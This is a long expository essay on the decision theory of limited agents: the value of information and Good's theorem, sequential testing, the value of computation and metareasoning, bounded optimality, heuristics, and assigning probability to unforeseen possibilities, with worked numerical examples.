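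Radner and Stiglitz's result implies that if the price of information is proportional to the amount, nobody buys a small amount. When the price falls far enough, demand jumps from nothing to a lot. Agents also tend to specialise. Someone with ten hours for research may learn nothing useful by spending an hour on each of ten decisions, and might do better to spend all ten hours on one or two.

In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) replies that the result depends on how we measure the amount of information. He measures it by how far the information is expected to move the agent's credences, and lets the agent choose the most useful information of each amount. The first small amount then always has a positive marginal value, as long as the agent has a real choice to make, and marginal returns never increase.

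One measure of information that Whitmeyer allows is the expected fall in entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. In the water supply example, a test with 60% accuracy gives the council about 0.019 bits but is worth nothing. A 2.6% chance of learning the truth also gives 0.019 bits, but it is worth 2.6% of 4, or about 0.10. So if costs are proportional to bits, a region with 39 towns like this one would do better to inspect one supply thoroughly than to run a 60%-accurate test on all 39.

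Whitmeyer's result is therefore encouraging only for agents that can choose the kind of information they get. He also considers information that an adversary has chosen to be as useless as possible for its amount. If the agent has finitely many acts worth considering, the first small amount of such information is worth nothing from almost any starting credence.

### Testing one at a time

Ordering three tests at once wastes money if the first two agree. The council can instead run one test and use the result to decide whether to pay for another. It then needs a stopping rule, which determines when to stop testing and choose.

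Each pass multiplies the odds that the supply is sound by 9, and each fail divides them by 9. Only the difference between the number of passes and the number of fails matters. Suppose each test costs 0.4. Let *V* be the expected utility of testing at the initial credence of 80%, and *W* the expected utility of testing at 31%, after one fail. If the council adopts as soon as it is one pass ahead and declines as soon as it is two fails behind, then

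*V* = −0.4 + 0.74 × 9.19 + 0.26*W*,

*W* = −0.4 + 0.346*V*.

In the first equation, the supply passes 74% of the time and the council adopts it. Otherwise the council's credence falls to 31%. In the second, the supply passes 34.6% of the time, which returns the council's credence to 80%. Otherwise its credence falls to 5% and it declines. Solving the two equations gives *V* = 6.92 and *W* = 1.99.

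We can check that this is the best rule by comparing stopping with testing again. At 31%, stopping means declining, which is worth 0, and testing again is worth more. At 97%, stopping is worth 9.19 and one more test is worth 9.14. At 5%, stopping is worth 0 and another test is worth −0.13. The plan is worth 2.92 more than adopting without a test, and it uses 1.4 tests on average. Ordering the best number of tests all at once is worth only 2.46 more. The statistician Abraham Wald developed rules of this form in the 1940s.

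If tests cost only 0.1 each, the council should test again even after a pass. A single fail would only lower its confidence from 97% back to 80%, where it would still adopt, but a second fail would change its choice. So a result that cannot change the choice by itself can still have value if the agent can follow it up.

A Bayesian council's credence doesn't depend on its stopping rule. After one pass and no failures, its credence is 97%, whether it had planned one test or a hundred. If its initial 80% is calibrated, about 97% of the supplies it adopts under this rule will be sound.

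A company that relies on significance tests has to plan its checks in advance and use a stricter threshold if it wants to be able to stop early. Suppose it compares two identical versions of a web page at the usual 5% threshold. If it checks once, it has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If it checks at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 14%. The Bayesian council avoids this problem only if its starting credence is right, which shrinkage also required.

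Repeated tests help much less when they share an error. If the water fails because the sampling bottle was dirty, a second test from the same bottle will probably fail too, and the council should not divide its odds by 9 again. Running tests one at a time also takes longer than ordering several at once, so it suits decisions that can wait.

### Good's theorem

A council offered a free, relevant test seems to have no reason to refuse it. I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson as forerunners of the proof.

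Suppose the evidence will be one of several possible results *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on. Write *EU*(*a*) for the expected utility of act *a* now, and *EU*(*a* | *E*ᵢ) for its expected utility after result *E*ᵢ. Bayes' rule makes the present value of an act the average of its possible later values:

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*E*ᵢ) *EU*(*a* | *E*ᵢ).

Let *b* be the best act now. After any result the agent will choose whichever act is then best, and this act is at least as good as *b*:

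maxₐ *EU*(*a* | *E*ᵢ) ≥ *EU*(*b* | *E*ᵢ).

Multiplying each of these inequalities by *P*(*E*ᵢ) and adding them up gives

Σ *P*(*E*ᵢ) maxₐ *EU*(*a* | *E*ᵢ) ≥ Σ *P*(*E*ᵢ) *EU*(*b* | *E*ᵢ) = *EU*(*b*).

The left side is the expected utility of learning first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. They are equal only if *b* is still a best act after every possible result.

For the council, *b* is adopting. The right side is 0.74 × 9.19 − 0.26 × 10.77 = 4. On the left, the council declines after a fail, which replaces −10.77 with 0 and gives 6.8.

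The theorem is about averages. With probability 0.08, the supply is sound but fails the test, and the council gives up a gain of 10 because of the information. The council should still expect to do better with the test than without it.

In Good's theorem, the agent learns each result for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, also proves the theorem for uncertain evidence, such as a smudged laboratory report that makes a pass more likely but not certain.

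London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend the idea to agents that are unsure what they want. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and each wants it. When they think about why, they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they value. In general, an agent that values an option at 5 may find on reflection that one version of it is worth 7 and another is worth 3, and can then choose the better version. London and Mohseni assume that the agent's present valuation equals the average of the valuations it expects to reach after reflection. This assumption has a role like that of Bayes' rule in Good's proof.

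### Hidden costs and other people's reactions

People often ignore free information, such as most of the reviews of a vacuum cleaner they are about to buy. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* reports the standard Bayesian reply that learning has a hidden cost in such cases. Good assumed that the costs of collecting and using the evidence were negligible. Savage argued that information can't hurt because "the person is free to ignore the observation". But a resource-limited agent may have to read a document before it can tell whether to ignore it. This objection limits what counts as free but doesn't refute Good's theorem, and it leaves open how much calculation an agent should do on a piece of evidence.

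Wheeler argues that some exceptions don't involve hidden costs. Information can harm an agent if other people know the agent has it and react. His first example is George Akerlof's market for used cars. To use invented numbers, suppose half of a dealer's cars are good. A good car is worth €10,000 to a buyer and €8,000 to the dealer, and a bad one is worth €4,000 and €2,000. If nobody can tell them apart, an average car is worth €7,000 to a buyer and €5,000 to the dealer. They can trade at €6,000, and the dealer gains €1,000 per car on average.

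Now the dealer learns which cars are good, and buyers know he has. At €6,000 he would sell only the bad ones, so buyers won't pay more than €4,000. If he sells the bad cars at €3,000 and keeps the good ones, he gains €1,000 on only half his cars. He would have done better not to learn, or to learn in secret. Wheeler also describes a game from a textbook by Martin Osborne in which a player gets 2 if neither player knows the state of the world, but at most 1.5 if she knows it and her opponent knows that she does.

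Good's proof also requires that the probabilities of the states not depend on what the agent does. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz tests this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would also take an open box containing $1,000. Before choosing, she may look inside the closed box for free. Suppose she is sure she will refuse to look and take only the closed box, so she is confident it is full. Good's formula then assigns looking a value of about $1,001,000, since someone who sees the money will take both boxes. But if she looked, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the closed box empty.

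These exceptions are limited. The council's test can't change whether the water is sound, and no opponent is waiting to react to the result, so neither exception gives it a reason to refuse. (Wheeler's other main exception concerns agents with a range of probabilities in place of a single one.)

### Agents unsure how they will update

Good's agent has to be certain that it will update correctly, but Neth argues that a rational agent shouldn't be. People ignore base rates, and many believe that a fair coin is "due" to land tails after landing heads (the gambler's fallacy). A stroke or a drug could impair anyone's reasoning. An agent that gave such failures a probability of zero couldn't come to suspect them, whatever it learned.

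In Neth's first example, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so betting has an expected loss of 50 cents and she should not bet. She can look at the first toss before deciding. If she updates correctly, she will still think the second is equally likely to land either way, and she won't bet. But she thinks there is a probability *ε* that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90% sure of the opposite result, and bet. Looking therefore has an expected utility of −*ε*/2, so she should not look.

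In his second example, the information is relevant. The coin may be biased, and after seeing one head Ann should assign probability 2/3 to another. She could then make an even bet of $1 with an expected gain of 33 cents. But she might overreact and choose a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which has an expected loss of $2 at the correct probability of 2/3. (Neth has her become 90% confident, but the two bets are exactly tied at that point, so she must be slightly more confident to prefer the second.) If she overreacts with probability *ε*, looking is worth (1 − *ε*)/3 − 2*ε* dollars. This is negative when *ε* is above 1/7, in which case she should not look.

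Neth proves that even the slightest doubt of this kind makes free information harmful in some possible decision, and that such doubt never makes information more valuable. Both proofs assume that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act is actually best, which rules out lucky hunches.

In a particular decision, though, a small doubt about itself rarely gives an agent reason to refuse a relevant test that has much to offer. Suppose the council fears that testing itself will alarm it so much that it declines whatever the result. If the probability of this is *ε*, the test is worth 2.8(1 − *ε*) − 4*ε*, which is positive as long as *ε* is below about 41%.

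An agent may also be able to protect itself without refusing the information. Before the test, the council can resolve to adopt after a pass and decline after a fail. If it can keep to that resolution, it gets the full 2.8. Neth's examples concern agents who can't reliably commit in this way. An investor might avoid checking a portfolio every day for fear of giving too much weight to small fluctuations, and a teacher might mark essays without seeing the names for fear of giving too much weight to a student's earlier marks.

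Neth points out that artificial agents can malfunction too. He mentions a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that is meant to ensure that AI systems defer to humans. The model relies on information never having a negative value.

### Misreading the evidence

Ann reasons correctly now but fears that she will make a mistake later. *The benefits of being misinformed* (Roel and Staab, 2021) compares "naive" agents, which misread evidence without knowing it, with "sophisticated" agents, which misread it just as often but allow for it.

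In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have an infection. Deciding without a test is worth 5 if the doctor treats an infected patient or leaves a healthy one untreated, and 0 otherwise. Testing first causes a delay, so the right choice after a test is worth only 4, and the wrong one is still worth 0. Because the test is 75% accurate, testing is worth 3 on average, whatever the doctor's credence that the patient is infected. The doctor should therefore test when that credence is between 40% and 60%, treat immediately when it is higher, and leave the patient untreated when it is lower.

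Suppose a technician records a fifth of the positive results as negative. At a credence of 58%, testing and following the recorded result is worth 2.74, less than the 2.90 from treating immediately. A sophisticated doctor, who knows about the errors, therefore treats immediately, while a naive doctor, who doesn't, still thinks the test is worth 3 and orders it. Roel and Staab prove that misreading evidence never helps an agent whose beliefs are otherwise correct, and that naive agents never do better than sophisticated ones and sometimes do worse.

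A free test can leave the council worse off than no test. If the laboratory is right only 60% of the time but the council believes the figure is 90%, the council loses 0.8 on average by following the results instead of adopting without a test. If it knew the true figure, it would ignore the results and lose nothing.

Two mistakes can also offset each other, so correcting only one can make things worse. The overconfident council at 97% ignores the test, so the bad laboratory does it no harm. Now suppose 80% of such supplies are sound, but the council's credence is 93%. It believes the laboratory is 90% accurate, but the true figure is 85%. It declines the supply after a fail result, and gains 2.2 on average from the test. If it learns the true accuracy but keeps its initial credence at 93%, a fail lowers that credence only to 70%. It then adopts the supply whatever the result and loses that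 gain.

Roel and Staab show that a sophisticated agent can do worse than a naive one that holds the same wrong belief. An agent that discovers a fault in its evidence should therefore also check its starting credence before it stops testing.

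## When should an agent stop thinking?

An agent can improve a decision by buying a test result or by thinking harder about what it already knows. Thinking also takes time and money, so the agent needs to know when to stop. The value of computation is the gain in expected utility from calculating further before choosing. Researchers in artificial intelligence usually subtract the utility lost to the time and money spent calculating, so their value of computation is a net gain, unlike the value of information.

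### Why the standard theory gives thinking no value

An ideal agent already knows everything that follows from its evidence, so it can't learn anything new from a calculation. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, show that this has odd consequences. In their example, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1 million. The safe's combination is 40 binary digits long, and somebody offers to sell the agent the first 20 digits.

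The standard value-of-information formula gives those digits a value of zero because they don't change the agent's credences about the secret. Each of the 1,000 numbers is still as likely as before. But the digits reduce the combinations the agent has to try from about a trillion to about a million.

Halpern and Pass repair the theory by having the agent choose an algorithm instead of an act. Its utility then depends on what the algorithm achieves and how much computation it uses. Suppose the agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Without the digits, it has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe, and that chance is worth about 95 cents. With them, it is certain to succeed. The digits are therefore worth almost $1 million by the ordinary formula, applied to a choice between algorithms.

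Their other main example is a game about prime numbers. In the version in *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), a player sees a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining earns $1. If computation is free, the player should work out the answer, however long the number is. But guessing is better than declining only for a player who is more than 99.9% sure, and a correct answer earns only $1 more than declining. A less certain player should therefore decline once the calculation costs more than $1.

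A player who is unsure whether a number is prime has to treat something mathematically impossible as possible. Halpern and Pass allow this, as well as false beliefs about how long an algorithm will run. Otherwise the best algorithm would be trivial. If the number is prime, a program that prints "prime" and halts is fast and correct, but the player doesn't know whether this is the right program.

The same theory gives the value of a better algorithm. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10, declining is worth 1, and the number is equally likely to be prime or not. A player with no good test can expect little more than 1, so a fast and reliable test is worth almost 9. If the number is instead a random number below 2⁴⁰, the test is worth much less, because more than 96% of those numbers aren't prime and the player can say "not prime" without calculating.

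### What one more calculation is worth

An agent must often decide whether to improve a rough answer it already has, and it rarely chooses a complete algorithm in advance. Horvitz's 1987 paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, separates the benefit of further calculation to the decision from the harm caused by the delay.

One example is a program in an intensive-care unit that has to decide whether a patient with breathing trouble needs a costly treatment. The program estimates the probability of a certain condition by simulation, and the estimate becomes more precise as it runs. But the patient is gasping for breath, so an answer of any given precision is worth less the later it comes. The net value of the answer first rises and then falls, and the program should stop at the peak, even though its estimate would go on improving. If the patient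 gets worse, the answer loses value faster. A cruder method that improves faster at the start may then be better than the simulation, and in an extreme emergency a stored rule may be better than any calculation.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a rule for choosing individual calculations. The agent estimates how the result of each available calculation might change its choice, and how much it would gain on average. It then subtracts the expected loss from the delay. If the best calculation has a positive net value, the agent does it and repeats the process. Otherwise it acts. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the result of a calculation as "internal" information, which the agent can value in the same way as a test result.

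Suppose a delivery van's navigation program has to choose between the usual route, which takes 35 minutes, and a shortcut with two legs. It has traffic data for both legs but hasn't processed them yet. As far as it can tell, each leg is equally likely to take 10 or 30 minutes, so it expects the shortcut to take 40. Working out the time for one leg takes half a minute, and the van waits while the program calculates.

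Suppose the program calculates the time for the first leg. There is a 50% chance that the answer is 10 minutes, which would lower the expected time for the shortcut to 30 minutes, 5 minutes faster than the usual route. The calculation therefore saves 2.5 minutes on average and takes only half a minute, so the program should do it. If the first leg takes 30 minutes, the shortcut can't be faster than the usual route, and the program should stop. If it takes 10, the program should calculate the second leg too, because the van can still take the usual route if a slow second leg would make the shortcut take 40 minutes. This again saves 2.5 minutes on average. On a slower computer that needed 3 minutes per leg, the first calculation would take longer than the time it saved, so the van should leave at once.

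The rule relies on the agent's credences about its own thinking, so miscalibration can distort it. An agent will think too little if it is too sure of its first answer, just as the overconfident town council undervalued a water test, and too much if it is too sure that thinking will succeed. The language model that tried to settle 87 open conjectures estimated its chance of success at 62% on average, but succeeded on about 10%. If a solution were worth 100 units and an attempt used resources worth 20, the model's estimates would imply an average gain of 42 per attempt, but it would actually lose about 10.

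### Looking more than one step ahead

Now suppose the usual route takes 25 minutes. If the program finds that the first leg is fast, it still expects the shortcut to take 30 minutes, so it will take the usual route whatever the result. A program that estimates the value of each calculation separately therefore stops immediately.

This is a mistake. Both legs have a one-in-four chance of being fast together, in which case the shortcut takes 20 minutes and saves 5, so the average saving is 1.25 minutes. The program needs the second calculation only if the first leg is fast, so it does 1.5 calculations on average, which take 0.75 minutes. Planning to do both when the first leg is fast therefore gains half a minute on average.

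Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that an agent using the one-step rule may stop too early, but will never continue when the best possible policy would stop. They also proved that the best policy's average number of calculations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one calculation. For the van, this limit is 1.25/0.5, or 2.5 calculations.

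The limit applies only to the average, so an agent can be right to think longer about a single decision than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one-third or two-thirds. The agent can simulate the second option. If a success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts 0.005 from the payoff, the best policy is to keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two.

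Knowing the second option's true success rate would be worth only about 0.083, which is what the agent loses by running 17 simulations. But about once in 1,500 times, the agent will have run 18 simulations without successes or failures ever leading by two, and the two counts will be equal. It should still continue, because it can't recover what it has lost and it faces the same choice as it did at the beginning.

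This work also corrected a common way of searching for moves in games such as Go. Programs chose which moves to simulate with a method designed for slot machines, where trying a bad machine costs money. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so the method too rarely simulated moves that looked weak. Hay and colleagues' rules did better in Go than the slot-machine method.

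### Deciding how long to decide

To use any of these rules, the agent has to estimate what its calculations are worth, which also takes calculation. When the usual route takes 25 minutes, thinking gains the van only half a minute. A program that spent a minute estimating this gain would have done better to leave immediately. It could first work out whether the estimate was worth a minute, but then it would have to decide whether that calculation was worthwhile, and so on without end.

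*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) makes this regress precise. At every moment an agent can either act on its current plan or keep planning while the world changes around it, like a Mars rover that is still thinking as a sandstorm approaches. Lin proved that solving this larger problem perfectly is at most polynomially harder than planning, so the extra time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But it still takes longer than planning, so the agent has to divide its time between planning and deciding how much to plan. Lin's method may also require running the planner to the end, and by then the agent already has its plan and can't save time by stopping early.

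Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that deciding how to divide a fixed amount of thinking time among several possible actions is NP-hard, even when evaluating each action is extremely simple. With every known method for solving NP-hard problems, computing time grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger.

These results rule out a perfect decision about how long to think, but an imperfect one that takes little computation can still be worthwhile. Lin's practical method assumes that the agent will not think again after the next step, then checks again at every step. In simulations, it did best on problems where good decisions about thinking mattered most. Horvitz accepts in a footnote that someone has to limit this kind of reasoning by experience or rule of thumb.

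The simplest solution is a fixed policy, such as never keeping the van waiting for more than a minute. It takes almost no thought to apply, but it treats easy and hard cases alike. An agent can prepare better policies when it isn't busy. *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, which Horvitz and colleagues wrote in 1989, calls this "offline musing" and weights it by the problems the agent expects to meet.

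An agent can also practise on many problems in advance to learn a policy for which calculation to do next and when to stop. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats thinking as a sequence of moves. The agent's beliefs are its position, each calculation is a move that carries a penalty, and one move ends the thinking so that the agent acts on its current beliefs. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) points out that policies of this kind can also describe strategies for people to use.

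People can do a simple version of this by recording how often extra thought changed a decision and whether the change was an improvement. A stopping rule based on these records, like a recalibration curve, works only while new cases resemble the old ones.

### Judging the program

Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that no program can always find the best possible sequence of calculations for a decision, because the search for that sequence also takes time. They propose judging the agent's whole program rather than the thinking behind each decision. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better on average in its environment.

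A tournament chess computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, most of which don't play chess at all. At least one of them must have the best expected result under tournament conditions. That program may sometimes waste time or miss a good move, but its expected result already reflects the time it spends deciding what to calculate, so that time doesn't need to be counted separately.

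Russell and Subramanian could not identify the best chess program, so they worked out simpler cases. A mail-sorting machine reads an address and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three ways of reading an address. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always comes after 10 seconds, the machine should use the slowest one. But if the letter is equally likely to come at any moment in those 10 seconds, the slowest method will finish in time only 30% of the time, for an average of 0.21. Running all three in order, starting with the fastest, averages 0.25, because the machine usually has some answer to fall back on. (The 5-second method alone does equally well.)

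Somebody still has to find the best program. This is easy for the mail sorter because it has only three methods, and the designer knows the speed and quality of each. Halpern and Pass face the same difficulty. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the effort of working out which algorithm is best, and say that this suits players with enough experience to know how the algorithms behave. Bounded optimality therefore stops the regress inside the agent by giving the work to a designer, who has limited time too. This works well for a machine that will sort millions of letters, since the designer does the work only once, but it offers little help with a decision that nobody will face again.

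### Paying to depart from a default

Another approach, from Ortega and Braun's *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), starts from a default policy, which gives the probability that the agent would choose each act if it didn't think. Thinking changes these probabilities, and the agent incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change, so there is no need to model individual calculations.

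Let *Q*(*x*) be the default probability of act *x*, *P*(*x*) its probability after thinking, and *U*(*x*) its utility. In the notation of Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, the agent maximises

Σ *P*(*x*)*U*(*x*) − (1/*α*) Σ *P*(*x*) log[*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)].

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far *P* is from *Q*. *α* is higher when thinking takes fewer resources. In the solution, *P*(*x*) is proportional to *Q*(*x*) exp[*αU*(*x*)].

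Suppose a driver takes the usual route 90% of the time by default, and the shortcut is better by 2 units of utility. If *α* is 0, thinking takes too many resources for the driver to do any, so the driver takes the shortcut 10% of the time. This rises to 45% if *α* is 1 and 98% if *α* is 3. As *α* grows without limit, it approaches 100%, which is how often an ideal agent would take the shortcut.

The logarithm comes from a model of search. If one option in eight is acceptable, an agent that tries options at random needs eight attempts on average. Ortega and colleagues require effort to add up, so that narrowing eight options to two and then two to one takes the same total effort as going straight from eight to one. Only a logarithm meets this requirement. In base 2, the two steps take 2 and 1 units of effort, and the single step takes 3.

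They also argue that their theory avoids the regress, because their agent never calculates the cost of its own thinking. It improves its answer until something interrupts it, and only an outside observer sees a trade-off between utility and effort.

The theory is this simple because it assumes that a single number, *α*, can represent every limit on the agent. The logarithm can also understate the effort a search takes. Trying a million options takes 1,000 times as long as trying 1,000, but the logarithm only doubles. The theory is therefore more convincing as a description of how limited agents behave than as a guide to how long they should search.

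### Simple heuristics

Gerd Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten want to completely replace general principles of optimality with a collection of simple heuristics. For example, a person judging which of two German cities is larger might check whether only one has a football team in the top league. If so, the person picks that city and ignores everything else.

Horvitz also defends heuristics, but on expected-utility grounds. When delay does enough harm, a rough method has a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even for a strict Bayesian. The two positions are closer than they look. Somebody has to test the football rule on real cities to find out whether it is any good. Bounded optimality doesn't require a program to calculate expected utilities, so the football rule could be the best program for a person with ten seconds to answer. The remaining disagreement is over whether a general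 theory helps anyone find such rules, and so far it has done so mainly for small problems like the mail sorter.

### How people trade effort for accuracy

People often stop taking in evidence once they feel sure enough, and psychologists usually count this as a bias. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, show that a small penalty for absorbing information is enough to explain this behavior. In their model, a person guesses which of two equally likely states is true. Each signal points to the true state with the same probability, above one half. The person gains 1 for a correct guess and loses a fixed amount for each signal read.

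The best number of signals to read depends heavily on that cost. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time, and the person decides in advance how many to read and then goes with the majority. At a cost of 0.01 per signal, the best number is 11, which gives a 92% chance of being right. At a cost of 0.05, the best number is one, which gives a 70% chance.

The same model can explain how two people who are offered the same evidence come to opposite conclusions. Suppose two jurors both stop listening when they are at least 85% sure of either verdict. One starts out 60% sure that the defendant is guilty, and the other starts at 50%. The first two signals point to guilt and the next five to innocence, and each signal is again right 70% of the time. After two signals, the first juror is 89% sure of guilt and stops. The second is only 84% sure, keeps listening, and ends up 93% sure that the defendant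 is innocent. If the first juror had heard all seven signals, she would have been 89% sure of innocence.

In related work, Halpern and colleagues modelled people making repeated decisions in a changing world as very simple machines with a limited number of internal states. These machines behaved like the human participants in a series of experiments by Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth. If the world changes rarely enough, the machines' performance also approaches the best possible as their number of states grows.

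This shows that limited resources could produce the behaviour, but not that people are making the best use of those resources. If researchers can assume any burden of thinking they like, they can make almost any early stop look rational. To test the explanation, they would have to measure that burden separately, or reduce it and see whether people read more.

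## Can a possibility nobody has thought of be given a probability?

An agent can work out what a test or a calculation is worth only if it can list the possible results. It can't list events it has never imagined, but it may know from experience that such events happen and want to allow for them. One way to do this is to give some credence to a catch-all hypothesis, the claim that the truth is something not on the agent's list.

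### Leaving room for surprises

Some Bayesians think a limited agent can handle unforeseen events with ordinary probabilities. The agent would assign some probability to "something I haven't thought of" and consider in which direction surprises usually change the result.

The builder who gave himself an 80% chance of finishing a kitchen by June can use his records to estimate how likely he is to meet a problem he hasn't thought of. He finished only eight of his last twenty jobs on time. Suppose that something he had never thought of happened in ten of those jobs, and that he finished all ten late. He finished eight of the other ten on time, so 80% is right for jobs without surprises. But half of his jobs have one, so he should say 40%. He doesn't need to know whether the next surprise will be a bankrupt supplier or a colony of bats, only how often surprises happen and how often they make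 him late.

He should also expect his credence to move. It will fall to about 0% if a surprise comes and rise to 80% if the job gets past the point where surprises happen. His present 40% is the average of those two figures, since they are equally likely. He can therefore be very unsure how confident he will be in May and still have no reason to change his estimate today. But he does have a reason to wait before promising another customer a June start.

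Sometimes an agent has no idea whether unforeseen events will raise or lower its estimate. Someone who gives a 50% chance that a city will have more people in seventy years may see no reason why events they haven't imagined should make it grow rather than shrink. On this view, that person should stay at 50% but expect their estimate to move far from 50% within a few decades. Knightian uncertainty is then only a name for some of the limits of a bounded agent, such as being able to consider only a few hypotheses, and requires no special kind of probability.

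### What does "something else" predict?

The builder only needed to know how surprises affect one date, and he had records of that. It is harder to learn whether the truth is missing from a list of hypotheses, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under every hypothesis, and "something I haven't thought of" gives the evidence no definite probability.

The second investor in the firm that was hiding its losses gave fraud a credence of 5%, and the clean accounts raised it to nearly 6%. Suppose a third investor has never imagined this kind of fraud and gives the 5% to "something else". The clean accounts raise her credence by the same amount if "something else" would always produce them, and lower it to zero if it never would. She can't tell which is right, but her credence is small either way.

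Stranger evidence can make the range much wider. Suppose that, before she reads the accounts, she discovers that the firm rents twice as much warehouse space as its sales require. She would expect this only 1% of the time if the profit were real, and also only 1% of the time if there were an honest loss. Her new credence in "something else" depends on how likely the empty warehouses are under that hypothesis:

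| Chance of empty warehouses under "something else" | New credence in "something else" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 100% | 84% |

Some schemes she hasn't thought of would need empty warehouses, but she can't work out what proportion without thinking of them. Her starting credence of 5% was also a guess. For these two reasons, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) reserved no credence for an "Unknown Theory X" in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, which presents a model for assessing whether AI systems are conscious.

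The investor can still treat the warehouses as a warning. When every hypothesis on her list makes an observation very improbable, she has a reason to look for new hypotheses, and she can do so without assigning a probability to the catch-all. She has to be careful, though, because any long set of accounts contains a few improbable details.

### What an act is worth if the unforeseen happens

To choose between acts, an agent also needs to know how well each would turn out if something unforeseen happened. Many decision analyses assume that every act would then be worth the same, so unforeseen events don't affect the choice. Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, objects that an unforeseen event often resembles a foreseen one in the ways that matter. He therefore estimates its value as the average value of the foreseen events it most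 resembles.

For example, suppose a shipping company can send a ship through a canal or around a cape. It puts the probability at 90% that the canal will be open, 3% that an accident will close it, 2% that a strike will close it, and 5% that something unforeseen will happen. If the company ignores the last 5% and rescales the rest to total 100%, the chance of a closure is 5.3%. Suppose instead that it thinks four-fifths of the unforeseen events would also close the canal. Bordley's method values these like a mixture of accidents and strikes, and drops the remaining fifth, which resemble nothing on the list. After rescaling, the chance of a closure is 9.1%. If the canal route saves €100,000 when the canal is open and loses €1.4 million when it is closed, the company should use the canal if the chance of a closure is 5.3%, but go around the cape if it is 9.1%.

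The method depends on the company's judgment that most surprises would close the canal. It also can't represent a surprise worse than everything on the list, because it takes all its values from listed events. It is therefore better suited to new variants of known problems than to new kinds of catastrophe.

Bordley also uses unforeseen events to explain why a sensible agent might refuse both sides of a bet. Suppose a stranger offers to toss a coin, lets the agent choose heads or tails, and will pay €11 for a correct call and take €10 for a wrong one. If nothing else can happen, at least one side of the bet has a positive expected value. But the agent may suspect a trick. If it gives a 10% chance to a trick that would lose it €10 either way, and splits the rest equally between heads and tails, each side has an expected loss of 55 cents.

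Decision theorists often defend precise probabilities with arguments about which bets an agent should accept. Bordley concludes that these arguments don't apply when unforeseen events are possible, although he doesn't think this refutes Bayesianism. The agent in the example has precise probabilities, and they lead it to refuse both bets.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Statistics can sometimes estimate the probability of something new. Suppose a factory has recorded 100 failures, and 12 of them are of kinds seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 12/100, or 12%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea.

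This works because the next failure is in nearly the same position as one picked at random from the file. If someone had seen all the failures except one chosen at random, that one would have had a 12% chance of being a new kind to them, since 12 of the 100 failures are the only ones of their kind. The next failure differs in that it follows 100 others instead of 99.

The algebra shows how little this difference matters. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of all failures that are of kind *i*. After *n* failures, the next one is new if it is of some kind *i* and none of the earlier ones was, so the average chance of a new kind is

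Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ.

The average share of one-off failures in the file is

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

With 100 records, these two figures never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points, whatever the shares are. Chance variation matters more, since with 12 one-offs in 100 records the estimate has a standard error of at least three percentage points. But the factory can make the estimate without knowing which kinds are missing, or even how many there are.

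The estimate assumes that the next failure comes from the same source as the recorded ones, and that the order of the failures carries no information. If the engineers permanently fix every kind of failure in the file, all later failures will be new kinds. A saboteur who has read the file may choose a method because it isn't there. If the factory loses the records of its worst failures in the fires they caused, the file is not a fair sample.

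The estimate also depends on how the factory sorts its failures. If it counts every pump failure as the same kind, it will have fewer one-offs than if it separates leaking seals from worn bearings. If it describes each failure in enough detail, all 100 will be one-offs and the estimate will be 100%. So the categories have to match the decision, for example by grouping failures that need the same repair.

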